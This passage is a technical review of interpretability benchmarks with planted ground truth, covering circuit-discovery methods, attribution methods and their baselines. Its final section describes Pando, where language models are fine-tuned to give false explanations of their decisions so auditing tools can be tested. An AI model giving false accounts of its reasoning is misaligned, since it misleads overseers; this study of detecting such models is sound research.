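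Strict IIT adds a third loss term to prevent this. During training, it replaces a spare component's activation on the base input with its activation on another input, and penalises the network if the output differs from the correct answer for the base. Gupta and colleagues used this method to build InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs, and one follows a simplified version of a proposed circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The main experiments use 16 of the Tracr-based networks, which Gupta and colleagues trained until they passed every swap of both assigned and spare components on validation data.

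### How well the planted circuits hold up

Gupta and colleagues first tested whether spare components affect the output. When they swapped activations between inputs, spare components almost never had an effect in the strictly trained networks, but some had large effects after ordinary IIT. Replacing a component's activation with its average gave similar results for the strict networks, but replacing it with zeros did not. In one network, zeroing the typical spare component changed 75% of the outputs. A likely reason is that the strict loss allows a spare component to contribute a constant, which stays the same when swapped between inputs. Setting it to zero removes a value that the rest of the network may depend on.

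A harder test replaces all the spare components with their averages at once. The accuracy of the 14 classification networks then ranged from 63% to 100%. For the network that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, no output was within 0.05 of the correct value. Almost 99% were within 0.5, but always answering 0.5 would be within 0.5 of every possible fraction.

Part of this weakness may arise because training swapped only one spare component at a time. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*, suggest that two spare heads could learn to act as backups for each other, so that neither matters unless both change. Their version of the loss swaps each spare component with probability one half. Gupta and colleagues adopted this change for 69 networks they added later.

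To test whether the strict networks resemble ordinary ones, Gupta and colleagues trained other transformers on the same tasks without any swaps. In one MLP for the "x" task, the KL divergence between weight distributions was 0.16 for the ordinary and strict networks and 6.87 for the ordinary and compiled ones. They also ran a circuit-discovery method on each kind of network, removed the components it rejected at various thresholds, and measured the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the results for ordinary networks had a correlation of 0.80 with those for strict networks, 0.57 with those for compiled networks, and 0.86 with those for networks trained with standard IIT. Strict training therefore removes the most obvious oddities of compiled weights, but the networks are still very small and each performs a single task.

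### Scoring the search for a circuit

The methods that Gupta and colleagues compared differ mainly in how they determine which edges matter. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to a later component.

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) works backwards from the output. It patches one edge at a time and removes the edge if the output hardly changes. This takes at least one run of the network per edge, so the computation required grows quickly with the size of the network.

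Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$(a_u - a'_u) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v},$$

where $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are $u$'s activations on the original and the alternative input, $a_v$ is the input to $v$, and $m$ is the measure of the output. The method needs only a few passes through the network, but it assumes that $m$ changes in a straight line. Suppose the output equals an activation up to a maximum of 1, and the activation is 3 on the original input and 0 on the alternative. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

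EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several points between the two inputs. With points at 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7, the average slope is 0.4 and the estimate is $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$, close to the true effect of 1. Using five points takes about five times as much computation as EAP, regardless of the number of edges.

Subnetwork probing instead trains a mask over the network, with a penalty for keeping too much. One version masks components and another masks edges.

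Gupta and colleagues scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) over edges. This is the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit, so perfect ranking scores 1 and random ranking scores 0.5 on average. Across the 16 networks, a randomly drawn ACDC score is higher than a randomly drawn EAP score 91% of the time. It is higher than a score from component-level subnetwork probing 74% of the time, and higher than an EAP-IG score only 56% of the time. The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG isn't statistically significant, so EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, which is slower.

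ACDC also beat edge-level subnetwork probing, with a p-value of 0.028, but the figure here is only 54%. The simplest correction for comparing ten pairs of methods would require a p-value of 0.005, which this result does not meet. Plain EAP may have performed poorly partly because of the benchmark, since Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were unusually small, possibly because the networks had been trained to perfect accuracy.

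### The missing baselines

Gupta and colleagues compare the methods with each other but not with a random ranking. Knowing that a random ranking scores 0.5 on average isn't enough, because random scores vary widely when a circuit has few edges. With $P$ edges in the circuit and many outside it, the standard deviation of a random ranking's AUROC is about $1/\sqrt{12P}$, which is 0.09 for ten circuit edges and 0.20 for two. With two circuit edges, a random ranking scores 0.7 or more 18% of the time.

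In eight of the 16 networks, the reported effects of the planted circuit's components don't vary at all, which suggests that the circuit has only one component. Many of the tasks, such as deciding whether a word has an odd number of letters, can be solved by looking up each token separately. Anders and Garriga-Alonso judged that some of the tasks didn't work as intended and that others were pure memorisation. They considered five of the 16 networks the most robust, including the "x" network.

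Another useful baseline would rank components by how much their activations vary between inputs. Gupta and colleagues say that strict training makes components outside the circuit constant on the task's inputs. If so, this ranking could find the circuit without patching or gradients, and it would succeed because of how the experimenters trained the network.

One result makes this concern more plausible. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) present CircuitLasso. It records activations on many inputs and uses linear regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. It doesn't intervene on the network or compute gradients. On the same 16 networks and the IOI network, they report that it recovers circuits about as accurately as EAP-IG in much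 less time. Linear regression may be a good way to find circuits, or these circuits may be unusually easy to see in recorded activations.

Yin and colleagues count the edges on which the recovered and planted circuits differ, and compare against EAP and EAP-IG. This score also needs an empty circuit as a baseline. If five of 50 possible edges belong to the circuit, a method that finds all five and adds six wrong ones makes six errors, while an empty circuit makes five.

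### MIB's ground-truth case

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for interpretability methods. It mostly uses ordinary language models but includes one network with a planted circuit, trained on the IOI task following the InterpBench approach. The comparison includes a random ranking as a baseline, and the table gives the AUROC results.

| Method | How it scores edges | AUROC |
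|---|---|---|
| Random | A random number for each edge | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | Patches each edge in turn | 0.28 |
| EAP | Slope at the original input | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Average slope between the two inputs | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | Average slope between activations, one layer at a time | 0.81 |
| Node attribution patching | As EAP, but for individual neurons | 0.30 |
| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | As EAP-IG, but for individual neurons | 0.62 |
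| Information flow routes | Similarity between a component's output and the next one's input | 0.71 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | A trained mask over edges | 0.74 |

Most of the edge methods clearly beat the random ranking. EAP did even better, at 0.78, when average activations replaced those from an alternative input. But all these scores come from one network, so differences of a few hundredths aren't a good reason to choose one method over another. On this network, EAP did as well as the version of EAP-IG that averages between inputs, although it did far worse on the 16 networks of Gupta and colleagues.

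The strangest score is 0.28 for exact edge patching, which directly measures the effects that EAP approximates. A score this far below 0.5 means that edges outside the circuit usually ranked above edges in it. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they ran the slow method on fewer examples, and patching edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. The second reason applies equally to EAP, so it can't explain why EAP scored 0.73. Either something went wrong in the exact run, or EAP's score on this network doesn't come from estimating the effects accurately. Information flow routes, which also uses no interventions, scored well too, a further sign that the planted circuit can be found without causal tests.

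### Can a faithfulness score recognise the planted circuit?

Researchers can't compute an AUROC over edges on an ordinary network, so they judge a circuit by its faithfulness. They keep the circuit, replace the signals on all other edges, and measure how closely the output matches that of the full network. Faithfulness is a proxy, which researchers can test on networks with planted circuits.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested faithfulness scores on ten of the later InterpBench networks. They altered each planted circuit by swapping anywhere from one component to 75% of its components for others, keeping its size fixed. They then measured how often, of two circuits, the one with the higher faithfulness score agreed less often with the full network's answers on new inputs. In that comparison, both circuits received replacement signals from other inputs.

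The choice of replacement signal made a large difference in a network that swaps neighbouring elements in a list. When the replacement signals came from other inputs, faithfulness wrongly ranked an altered circuit above the planted one in 1.1% of comparisons. When they were zeros, it did so in 71.7%, and the altered circuits ranked higher agreed with the full network 61 percentage points less often on average. This fits the earlier finding that zeros remove constant signals the circuit depends on.

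Geng and colleagues also compared circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge-level subnetwork probing. When they measured faithfulness using signals from other inputs, the worse of two circuits from the same method scored higher in 2.5% to 16.2% of pairs. These mistakes had little effect on the InterpBench networks, where the average loss in agreement was between 0.1 and 0.4 points.

They attribute the errors to the replacement signals, which put the circuit in conditions that never occur in the full network. To test this, they selected 50 wrongly ranked InterpBench pairs and restored the original signals on some of the excluded edges. They tried up to 50 random sets of edges for each pair and confirmed successful sets on new inputs. This reversed the ranking in 47 of the pairs. A useful negative control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how many become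 wrongly ranked.

### Several circuits in one network

The InterpBench networks each perform one task and so have few features to store, which is why Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs on them. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to build networks with known circuits and with neurons that serve several features. To do this, they trained one transformer on several tasks whose circuits run through the same MLP.

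They designed four tasks by hand, such as checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated letters. A token at the start of each sequence indicates the task, and one attention head is assigned to read it. In IIT, a swap between tasks can give the algorithm a token outside its vocabulary, so they replaced such tokens with random ones from the right vocabulary.

The circuits were successfully trained to share an MLP, but the experiments did not test whether individual neurons respond to several features, and no SAEs were trained on the finished networks. A shared MLP doesn't guarantee shared neurons, since training might give each task its own neurons. If an SAE failed on these networks, a linear probe for the planted variables would help show whether the failure came from the SAE or the training.

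### More than one correct circuit

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues raised the more basic objection that several circuits can produce the same behaviour and several algorithms can describe the same network. If so, the circuit a method returns may be a valid explanation even if it differs from the planted one.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso use addition to illustrate part of the problem. A network that adds three numbers could compute $a+b$ first, compute $b+c$ first, or add all three in one step, and its answers would be the same. They argue that training produces one of these methods, or another that nobody has thought of, and that experiments on the network's internals can rule out the others.

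IIT is a stronger reply because it trains the network to use the chosen algorithm. In the example above, copying the assigned component from (6, 5, 1) into (2, 3, 4) gives $11 + 4 = 15$ if the component carries $a+b$, and $2 + 6 = 8$ if it carries $b+c$. A network that passes all such tests uses the component as the algorithm requires, at least on inputs like those in training. An explanation based on $b+c$ would be wrong about that component, even though it predicts the same sums.

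This determines what the assigned components do, but it doesn't make the list of circuit edges unique. Gupta and colleagues trained whole attention heads, so each head can perform its function in different ways internally. Geng and colleagues found that keeping only the edges on InterpBench's list can omit contributions from the circuit's components, so they kept every outgoing edge of each component. A method would get a lower AUROC for giving a high rank to an edge that carries a real contribution but isn't on the list.

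They also found that many different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. They ran EAP-IG 30 times on each network, using different inputs each time, and extracted circuits of the same size as the planted one. On six of the ten networks, the 30 runs returned 30 different circuits that agreed with the full network 100% of the time on average, to two decimal places. Across all ten, EAP-IG's circuits matched or beat the planted circuit, whose agreement ranged from 97.3% to 100%. Plain EAP did not always find such circuits, and on one of those six networks its circuits averaged only 26% agreement.

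The 30 circuits may differ less than this suggests. Keeping every outgoing edge makes the planted circuit larger than necessary, so the runs could share the essential edges and differ only in the unnecessary ones. To find out, a researcher could remove edges from each circuit until its behaviour changed and compare what was left. If the remaining circuits still differed, testing each one with the swaps used in training would show whether it carries out the planted algorithm or just gives the same answers.

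Ordinary networks have no planted algorithm to test against. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that no established method yields a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. It also found InterpBench too small to train a general circuit finder that learns from known examples, so it added new networks. Researchers can also use known algorithms to test explanations of what each component does, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds a benchmark for this on top of InterpBench. They can check an explanation of a component directly against the program, even when several sets of edges would give the same answers.

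## Attribution methods on data with planted relevant inputs

Circuit searches score a network's components, but researchers more often use attribution methods to score the parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image or the columns of a table. To test these methods, an experimenter can draw shapes on noisy backgrounds and train a network to classify the shapes. The network may also use pixels outside the shape, so the shape's pixels may be only part of the correct attribution.

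### Gradients, LIME and SHAP

Gradient saliency scores each input $x_i$ by the derivative of the network's output $f$ with respect to it. A variant multiplies the derivative by the input's value. To avoid missing effects that have levelled off, integrated gradients averages the derivative, as EAP-IG does for a network's edges. The average runs along a straight line from a reference input $x'$, such as an all-black image, to the actual input:

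$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Papers on attribution usually call the reference input the "baseline", although it isn't a rival method to beat.

LIME makes many altered copies of the input and runs the model on them. It then fits a simple model, usually linear, to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. It adds the inputs one at a time to a reference, records how much each addition changes the output, and averages over the possible orders.

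Attribution methods can rank inputs differently even for a simple linear model. For $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 10$, the gradients are 3 and 1, so $x_1$ ranks first. With zero as the reference, integrated gradients and SHAP both give 3 and 10, so $x_2$ ranks first.

### Saliency maps of randomised networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones in 17 steps, from the output layer down, and compared the map at each step with the original. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training images, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

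Gradient saliency passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which highlights regions that raise the class score through the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, and its combination with GradCAM both failed. Their maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several randomization steps, and the absolute scores still resembled the originals, but the ranking of the signed scores lost almost all similarity to the original ranking once the top layers were randomized.

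An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network, produced pictures much like those of Guided Backprop. Adebayo and colleagues explain this using a network with one small convolutional filter. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant and changes only near an edge. The gradient therefore shows the image's edges even when the filter is random.

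The mixed result for integrated gradients is less damaging than it looks. With a black reference, black pixels score zero whatever the weights, because they don't differ from the reference. So on a picture of a white digit, the map must follow the digit, and we can learn about the network only from differences within the digit.

Passing the test is also weak evidence for a method. A map made by seeding a random-number generator with the weights would change completely when the weights changed, so it would pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on an image transformer and took the low similarity between the maps before and after the weights changed as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The test supports only the conclusion that the maps depend on the weights.

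### Suppressor variables

Testing whether an attribution map is correct requires knowing which inputs are relevant, and sometimes that question has two possible answers. Let a target $s$ and some noise $n$ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A model receives $x_1 = s + n$ and $x_2 = n$. The best predictor is $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $s$. Because $x_2$ is independent of $s$, it can't predict $s on its own, but without it the model could explain only half the variance of $s$. Statisticians call a variable like $x_2$ a suppressor, because it lets the model suppress the noise in another variable.

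Suppose $s = 1$ and $n = 3$, so $x_1 = 4$, $x_2 = 3$ and the output is 1. The gradients are 1 and $-1$. Integrated gradients with a zero reference gives 4 and $-3$, and so does SHAP if it fills in missing inputs independently of the others. If $x_1$ contained ten times as much of the noise, the best predictor would be $x_1 - 10x_2$, and $x_2$ would score $-30$. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) cites an earlier proof that many popular methods can give a suppressor arbitrarily high importance.

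Whether the large score for $x_2$ is an error depends on the question. It would mislead a doctor who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease, because $x_2$ by itself carries none. The score is correct for an engineer who wants to know what the model does. Changing $x_2$ from 3 to 0 changes the output from 1 to 4, so a broken sensor for $x_2$ would ruin the predictions.

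SHAP can also fill in missing inputs with values that fit the known ones. The expected output is then 2 given only $x_1 = 4$, and 0 given only $x_2$. Averaging over the two orders of adding the inputs gives $x_1$ a score of 1.5 and the suppressor $x_2$ a score of $-0.5$, which is smaller in magnitude than before but still not zero.

### Planted shapes in XAI-TRIS

Clark and colleagues count an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, or if the experimenter built in such an association. Their benchmark has 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels for each setting, with T-shaped and L-shaped figures made of four square blocks. In the linear task, a T appears near the top left or an L near the bottom right. A second task combines the shape with the background by multiplication. In a third, the shape can appear anywhere, in any of four rotations. In the last, both shapes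 appear in every image, each brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match in brightness.

The backgrounds are independent noise, smoothly varying noise or photographs. Clark and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the linear task, and a fully connected network and a convolutional network on all four tasks. They tested 16 attribution methods against four maps that don't depend on the model: two edge filters (Sobel and Laplace), random numbers, and the image itself.

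Clark and colleagues score a map partly by the share of all importance that falls on the planted pixels. A random map should score about the share of the image that those pixels cover. That is 12.5% for two shapes made of 8-by-8 blocks and 1.6% for the smaller moving shape, or somewhat more in both cases because they blur the edges. A score of 10% would therefore be below chance in the first case and well above it in the second. A second score measures how far the importance would have to move to turn the map into the planted shape.

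No method did best overall, and smooth backgrounds usually led to lower scores than independent noise. With smooth backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly every attribution method on both the moving-shape and two-shape tasks. The networks had learned these tasks, with at least 99.5% accuracy. The filter probably scored higher because the shape had the only sharp edges in the picture. Clark and colleagues smoothed the background over a distance nearly seven times as long as the one they used for the shape. They also caution that the moving shapes stood out unusually clearly.

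The edge filter is therefore the better choice for a researcher who wants to locate the shape. But the attribution methods may describe the networks correctly despite their low scores, because the best way to classify these images uses the background. On the linear task, the logistic regression reached about 90% accuracy with independent noise and 100% with a smooth background, even though the shapes were fainter against the smooth background. Comparing only the average brightness at the two positions would have given little more than 50% accuracy on the smooth background, by a rough calculation from the published settings. The regression must therefore have cancelled the background by comparing nearby pixels, presumably including some just outside the shape. A faithful map would highlight those pixels, and the benchmark would count them as false positives.

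PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods designed partly to deal with suppressors, did well on the linear task and best of all on the task with two fixed shapes. They did worse when the shape moved. Clark and colleagues explain that these methods tend to learn the whole planted pattern, which helps when the pattern is always in the same place. The maps differed greatly between the fully connected and the convolutional network, even where both were accurate. We can't tell whether the methods or the networks caused this difference without knowing which pixels each network used.

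*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) continues this line of work with the same images and with brain scans that contain artificial lesions.

### Handcrafted networks in XAI-Units

Writing the weights by hand removes doubt about what the network uses. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) did this for small networks that each show one simple behaviour, such as adding up weighted inputs or computing a logical OR. They derived the true attributions by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero. The table gives the mean squared error of several methods on these networks. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values.

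| Method | Weighted sum | Interaction | Conflict | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 3.287 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.352 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 |

In the conflict task, one input cancels another, much as a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. The cancellation switches off a ReLU, so the gradient is zero and gradient methods score both inputs zero. Shapley sampling does better because it also tests each input without the other. KernelSHAP should give the same scores as Shapley sampling if both use the same reference, so most of its error probably comes from poor estimation.

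Some of the other errors may only reflect a choice of convention. Suppose the output is $x$ when a switch is off and $3x$ when it is on. With $x = 2$ and the switch on, the output is 6. If we start from $x = 0$ with the switch off and change $x$ first, $x$ contributes 2 and the switch then contributes 4. In the other order, the switch contributes nothing and $x$ contributes 6. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 4 for $x$ and 2 for the switch. But starting from the complete example, removing $x$ lowers the output by 6, and turning off the switch lowers it by 4. Both answers describe the model correctly, so a method that follows one convention will appear to make errors when the ground truth follows the other.

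The comparison includes neither a random attribution nor one that gives every input zero, so it can rank the methods but can't show whether an error of 0.175 is large. It did expose a bug in a popular software library. DeepLIFT, a method related to integrated gradients, had an average error of 62.9 on a task where it should have had none. Lee and colleagues found that the library applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, and correcting this brought the error to zero.

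Lee and colleagues also trained networks on images of objects against textured backgrounds. When every object appeared equally often with every background, three gradient-based methods applied to a convolutional network put 94 to 96% of the importance on the object. When certain objects usually came with certain backgrounds, this share fell to between 50 and 53%. The researchers explain that the network had learned to rely on the background. An accurate method scored against the object's outline would therefore look much worse on the second network than on the first.

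### The same method on a function and on a fitted model

*How do features act in an individual prediction* (Oh, 2026) scores each method twice, first on the planted function itself and then on models fitted to noisy samples from it. Errors on the planted function come from the method, while errors on a fitted model may come from the method or the model.

The study looks for interactions, pairs of inputs whose joint effect isn't the sum of their separate effects. In $f = x_1 + x_2 + 5x_3x_4$, the only such pair is $x_3$ and $x_4$. Oh selects the top-ranked pairs, as many as were planted, and measures the share that are correct. Eight inputs form 28 pairs, so a random ranking would score about 4% on average with one planted pair and 11% with three.

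A Shapley-based method called k-SII scored 100% on the functions and 94 to 95% on the fitted models, which were a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network. Oh's own method scored 99.8% on the functions and 86 to 91% on the models. Both methods scored far above chance. On a function without interactions, k-SII correctly found none. On the models fitted to that function, the largest interaction it found was 1 to 4% of the output's standard deviation. Some of this is probably real, since fitted models can contain interactions that the original function lacks, and reporting those would be correct for the model even though it would be wrong for the function.

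Different kinds of interaction can have the same strength. For example, suppose two independent inputs are each high half the time. For a logical OR with both high, the output is 1 with both known, 1 with either one known, and 0.75 on average with neither known, so the interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0.75 = -0.25$. For a logical AND with the first high and the second low, it is also $0 - 0.5 - 0 + 0.25 = -0.25$. In the OR case, either high input is enough to make the output 1, while in the AND case, the low input makes the output 0 even though the other is high.

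Oh labels each input by how it acts, such as redundant or switched off, by comparing its effect alone, its effect in context, and the effect of all the other inputs. The labels on fitted models matched those on the true function 95% of the time. A simpler baseline, which labels each comparison sample separately and takes the majority label, matched only 42 to 52% of the time.

### Measuring what a trained model uses

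*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) takes the ground truth from the trained model instead of the planted rule. It builds on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures whose classes depend on combinations of parts such as beaks and wings. The framework measures how important a wing is by removing it and recording how much the model's output changes. The training data included birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird isn't an unfamiliar input. The method also works for an inaccurate model, because it measures what the model does.

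They turned the birds into white silhouettes on black and scored how well each method separated relevant pixels from the rest, where a random map scores 0.5. Gradient saliency scored 0.50, integrated gradients 0.51 and DeepLIFT 0.56, while KernelSHAP scored 0.85 and LIME 0.93. But LIME and KernelSHAP received the image already divided into regions by a separate algorithm, which isolated the bird from the background. A copy of the silhouette, made without using the model, might have scored about as well. On a second measure, the overlap between the true and estimated shares of importance, LIME came last with 0.29, and the best methods reached only 0.38.

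They also converted each silhouette's outline into a sequence of distances from its centre. RISE, which hides random parts of the input and records the effect, best separated relevant from irrelevant points, with a score of 0.71, while KernelSHAP scored 0.50.

A third test used a table with three inputs, whose planted weights were 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Gradient saliency had an overlap of 0.98, against 0.64 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for LIME. The design almost guarantees this result, because Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define an input's importance as the change in output when the input falls by one hundredth of its range, and a gradient measures the effect of a very small change. The other methods measure the effects of larger changes, so their lower scores don't necessarily mean they are wrong.

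A simple baseline that gives all three inputs equal scores would have helped here too. If the trained model's sensitivities follow the planted function, this baseline would have an average overlap of roughly 0.7, higher than every method tested except gradient saliency and LORE, a rule-based method that scored 0.78.

### Whether the truth belongs to the data or the model

Clark et al. defend judging attribution methods against the data because, they argue, people often expect these methods to find inputs that are truly related to the target. They add that tests of faithfulness to the model can reward methods for crediting suppressors. Lee et al. and Miró-Nicolau et al. want methods to describe the model, even when it relies on a misleading correlation. Oh traces the choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data" to papers from 2020 and says the right choice depends on the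 purpose.

But the version based on the data requires information that the model alone can't provide. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ were independent and the target were their difference. The best model would again be $x_1 - x_2$, as in the suppressor example, but $x_2$ would now be related to the target. A method that examines only the model must give the same attributions in both cases. To meet Clark and colleagues' criterion, it also needs information about how the inputs vary together. A fair baseline on their benchmark would therefore use the training data, and perhaps the labels, without the model.

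The model's version avoids this problem but does not specify what it means to remove an input. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) studied Deletion, a common faithfulness test that replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how quickly the output falls. It compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 images, and found that their ranking depended heavily on what replaced the pixels.

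They proved that this happens even for linear models. Integrated gradients and gradient times input are optimal if the test replaces inputs with zeros, while plain gradient saliency is optimal if it adds random noise. In the earlier example, $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ with inputs 1 and 10, setting $x_1$ to zero changes the output by 3 and setting $x_2$ to zero changes it by 10, so $x_2$ matters more. But adding the same amount of noise to either input changes the output three times as much through $x_1$, so $x_1$ matters more. The correct ranking therefore depends on how the experimenter changes the inputs, even when every weight is known.

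In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) instead test whether one can rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation. They turn the scores into one curve per input, add the curves, and compare the total with the model's output on new data. In the suppressor example, curves that credit both inputs reproduce $x_1 - x_2$ exactly, but an explanation that gives $x_2$ no credit accounts for at most half the variance.

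They also damaged explanations to test whether existing quality scores would detect the damage. A measure called infidelity failed to detect a shuffled explanation, and measures that reward simplicity gave damaged explanations better scores than intact ones. Their own test adds up separate curves, which can't reproduce an interaction, so a method that described an interaction correctly would not score any better for it.

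## Language models fine-tuned to follow a planted rule

Researchers can ask a language model, unlike a shape classifier, why it gave an answer. If it tells them, an interpretability tool that finds the same reason adds nothing. The tool can still seem to help, even though asking the model, or just observing its answers, would have helped as much. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder, and their benchmark, *Pando*, controls for it. The benchmark's models follow a planted rule, and the experimenters also choose what each model says about that rule.

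### How Pando is built

Each Pando model makes yes-or-no decisions about inputs with ten named fields. Five of the fields have two possible values, and the other five are whole numbers. In one scenario, the model recommends whether to buy a car, given fields such as brand, colour and price. In the others, it recommends films or judges whether a request violates a policy.

The planted rule is a decision tree, a series of tests that ends in yes or no. Depths range from 1 to 4. A tree of depth 3, for example, uses three of the ten fields, and every path tests all three.

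To plant a tree, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B (trained it further) on 100,000 inputs paired with the tree's answers. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to some of them. The training inputs used about 1,000 wordings and the test inputs used a single new one, so that a model could not rely on phrasing. They kept only models that followed the planted tree on more than 95% of new inputs.

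A third of the models learned only to answer yes or no. Another third also learned to give the true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off". The rest learned to give a false reason from a second tree, which used entirely different fields. There were 720 models in total, 20 for each combination of scenario, depth and type of explanation.

For each fine-tuned model, every method uses the same ten inputs and the model's answers to them. GPT-5.1 receives these pairs, along with one tool's output on the same inputs, and writes a rule in words. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to 90 other inputs, and the score is the share of the fine-tuned model's answers that it predicts correctly. One baseline gives GPT-5.1 only the ten pairs. Another adds the fine-tuned model's own explanations, which the researcher gets by starting its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue.

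Two more baselines use the ten pairs without a language model. Nearest neighbour copies the answer of the most similar input. Tree voting draws 200,000 random trees, discards those that get any of the ten answers wrong, and has the rest vote on each new input.

### One planted rule, from answers to score

One of the car models decides only by fuel economy. Its ten answers were yes for cars with 25, 27, 29 and 30 miles per gallon (mpg), and no for cars with 35, 45, 55, 55, 58 and 59. Relevance patching, one of the tools under test, gave fuel economy an average importance of 20.7, followed by horsepower with 9.8. GPT-5.1 then wrote the rule "yes if mpg is at most 32", which predicted 97% of the other answers. The errors are probably for cars just above 32 mpg, because the ten answers don't include any cars between 30 and 35 mpg, so the exact cutoff can't be determined from them.

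The tool wasn't necessary here because the ten pairs alone point to fuel economy, the only single field that separates the yes answers from the no answers.

The example comes from an improved procedure that combines relevance patching with asking the model. When one field's score is more than 1.5 times the next highest, the procedure writes that field into the start of the model's reply. For the first car, fuel economy scored 43.1 and horsepower 17.0, and the explanation was "no, because the mpg is 35". The model presumably added only the words "is 35". An auditor who treated the explanation as independent confirmation of the tool's finding would be counting the tool's output twice.

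The planted rule in a second car model uses colour, horsepower and drivetrain. Relevance patching correctly ranked these three fields highest, but GPT-5.1 then chose a rule that used only colour and drivetrain, which predicted 75% of the answers.

### What each tool computes

The simplest tool in the comparison is gradient saliency, which adds up the gradients for all the tokens that describe a field. Relevance patching does the same with a modified gradient. It works backwards through the network, replacing the slope of each nonlinear function with the function's output divided by its input, and treating attention weights and normalisation factors as constants. Where the network multiplies two signals, relevance patching splits the credit equally between them. In the earlier example of an output that levels off at 1, the ordinary slope is zero when the activation is 3. The modified slope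 is 1/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives the true effect of 1.

The logit lens converts an activation from an intermediate layer directly into scores for output tokens, skipping the remaining layers. The researcher then reads the highest-scoring tokens at each layer.

Circuit tracing replaces each MLP with a transcoder, an SAE-like network that uses a few active units to predict the MLP's output from its input. It then draws a graph of influences from the input tokens, through these units, to the answer. Pando's graphs were so large that Zhong and colleagues had to cut them to about 200,000 tokens of text. The main SAE method uses gradients to estimate which units most influence the answer, then lists them with a short description of each.

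The methods gave very different outputs on a model fine-tuned to say yes to every used car. Given a used BMW, relevance patching gave the car's condition the highest score, 7.85, only slightly ahead of price at 6.82. The logit lens showed mostly punctuation in early layers and "yes" in later ones, which shows the model's decision but not the reason for it. The SAE list included units for "code structure" and "artistic or cultural expressions". An SAE method that kept only descriptions related to cars found units for a car's condition, but it also found units for BMWs and for vehicle safety.

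### Asking against looking inside

The table gives the average accuracy in each setting, over 240 models. The last column gives an F1 score for how well the rules named the right fields for models without explanations.

| Method | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation | Fields named (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pairs only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Asking | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
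| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| Gradient saliency | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| SAE | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| Tree voting | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 68.0% |
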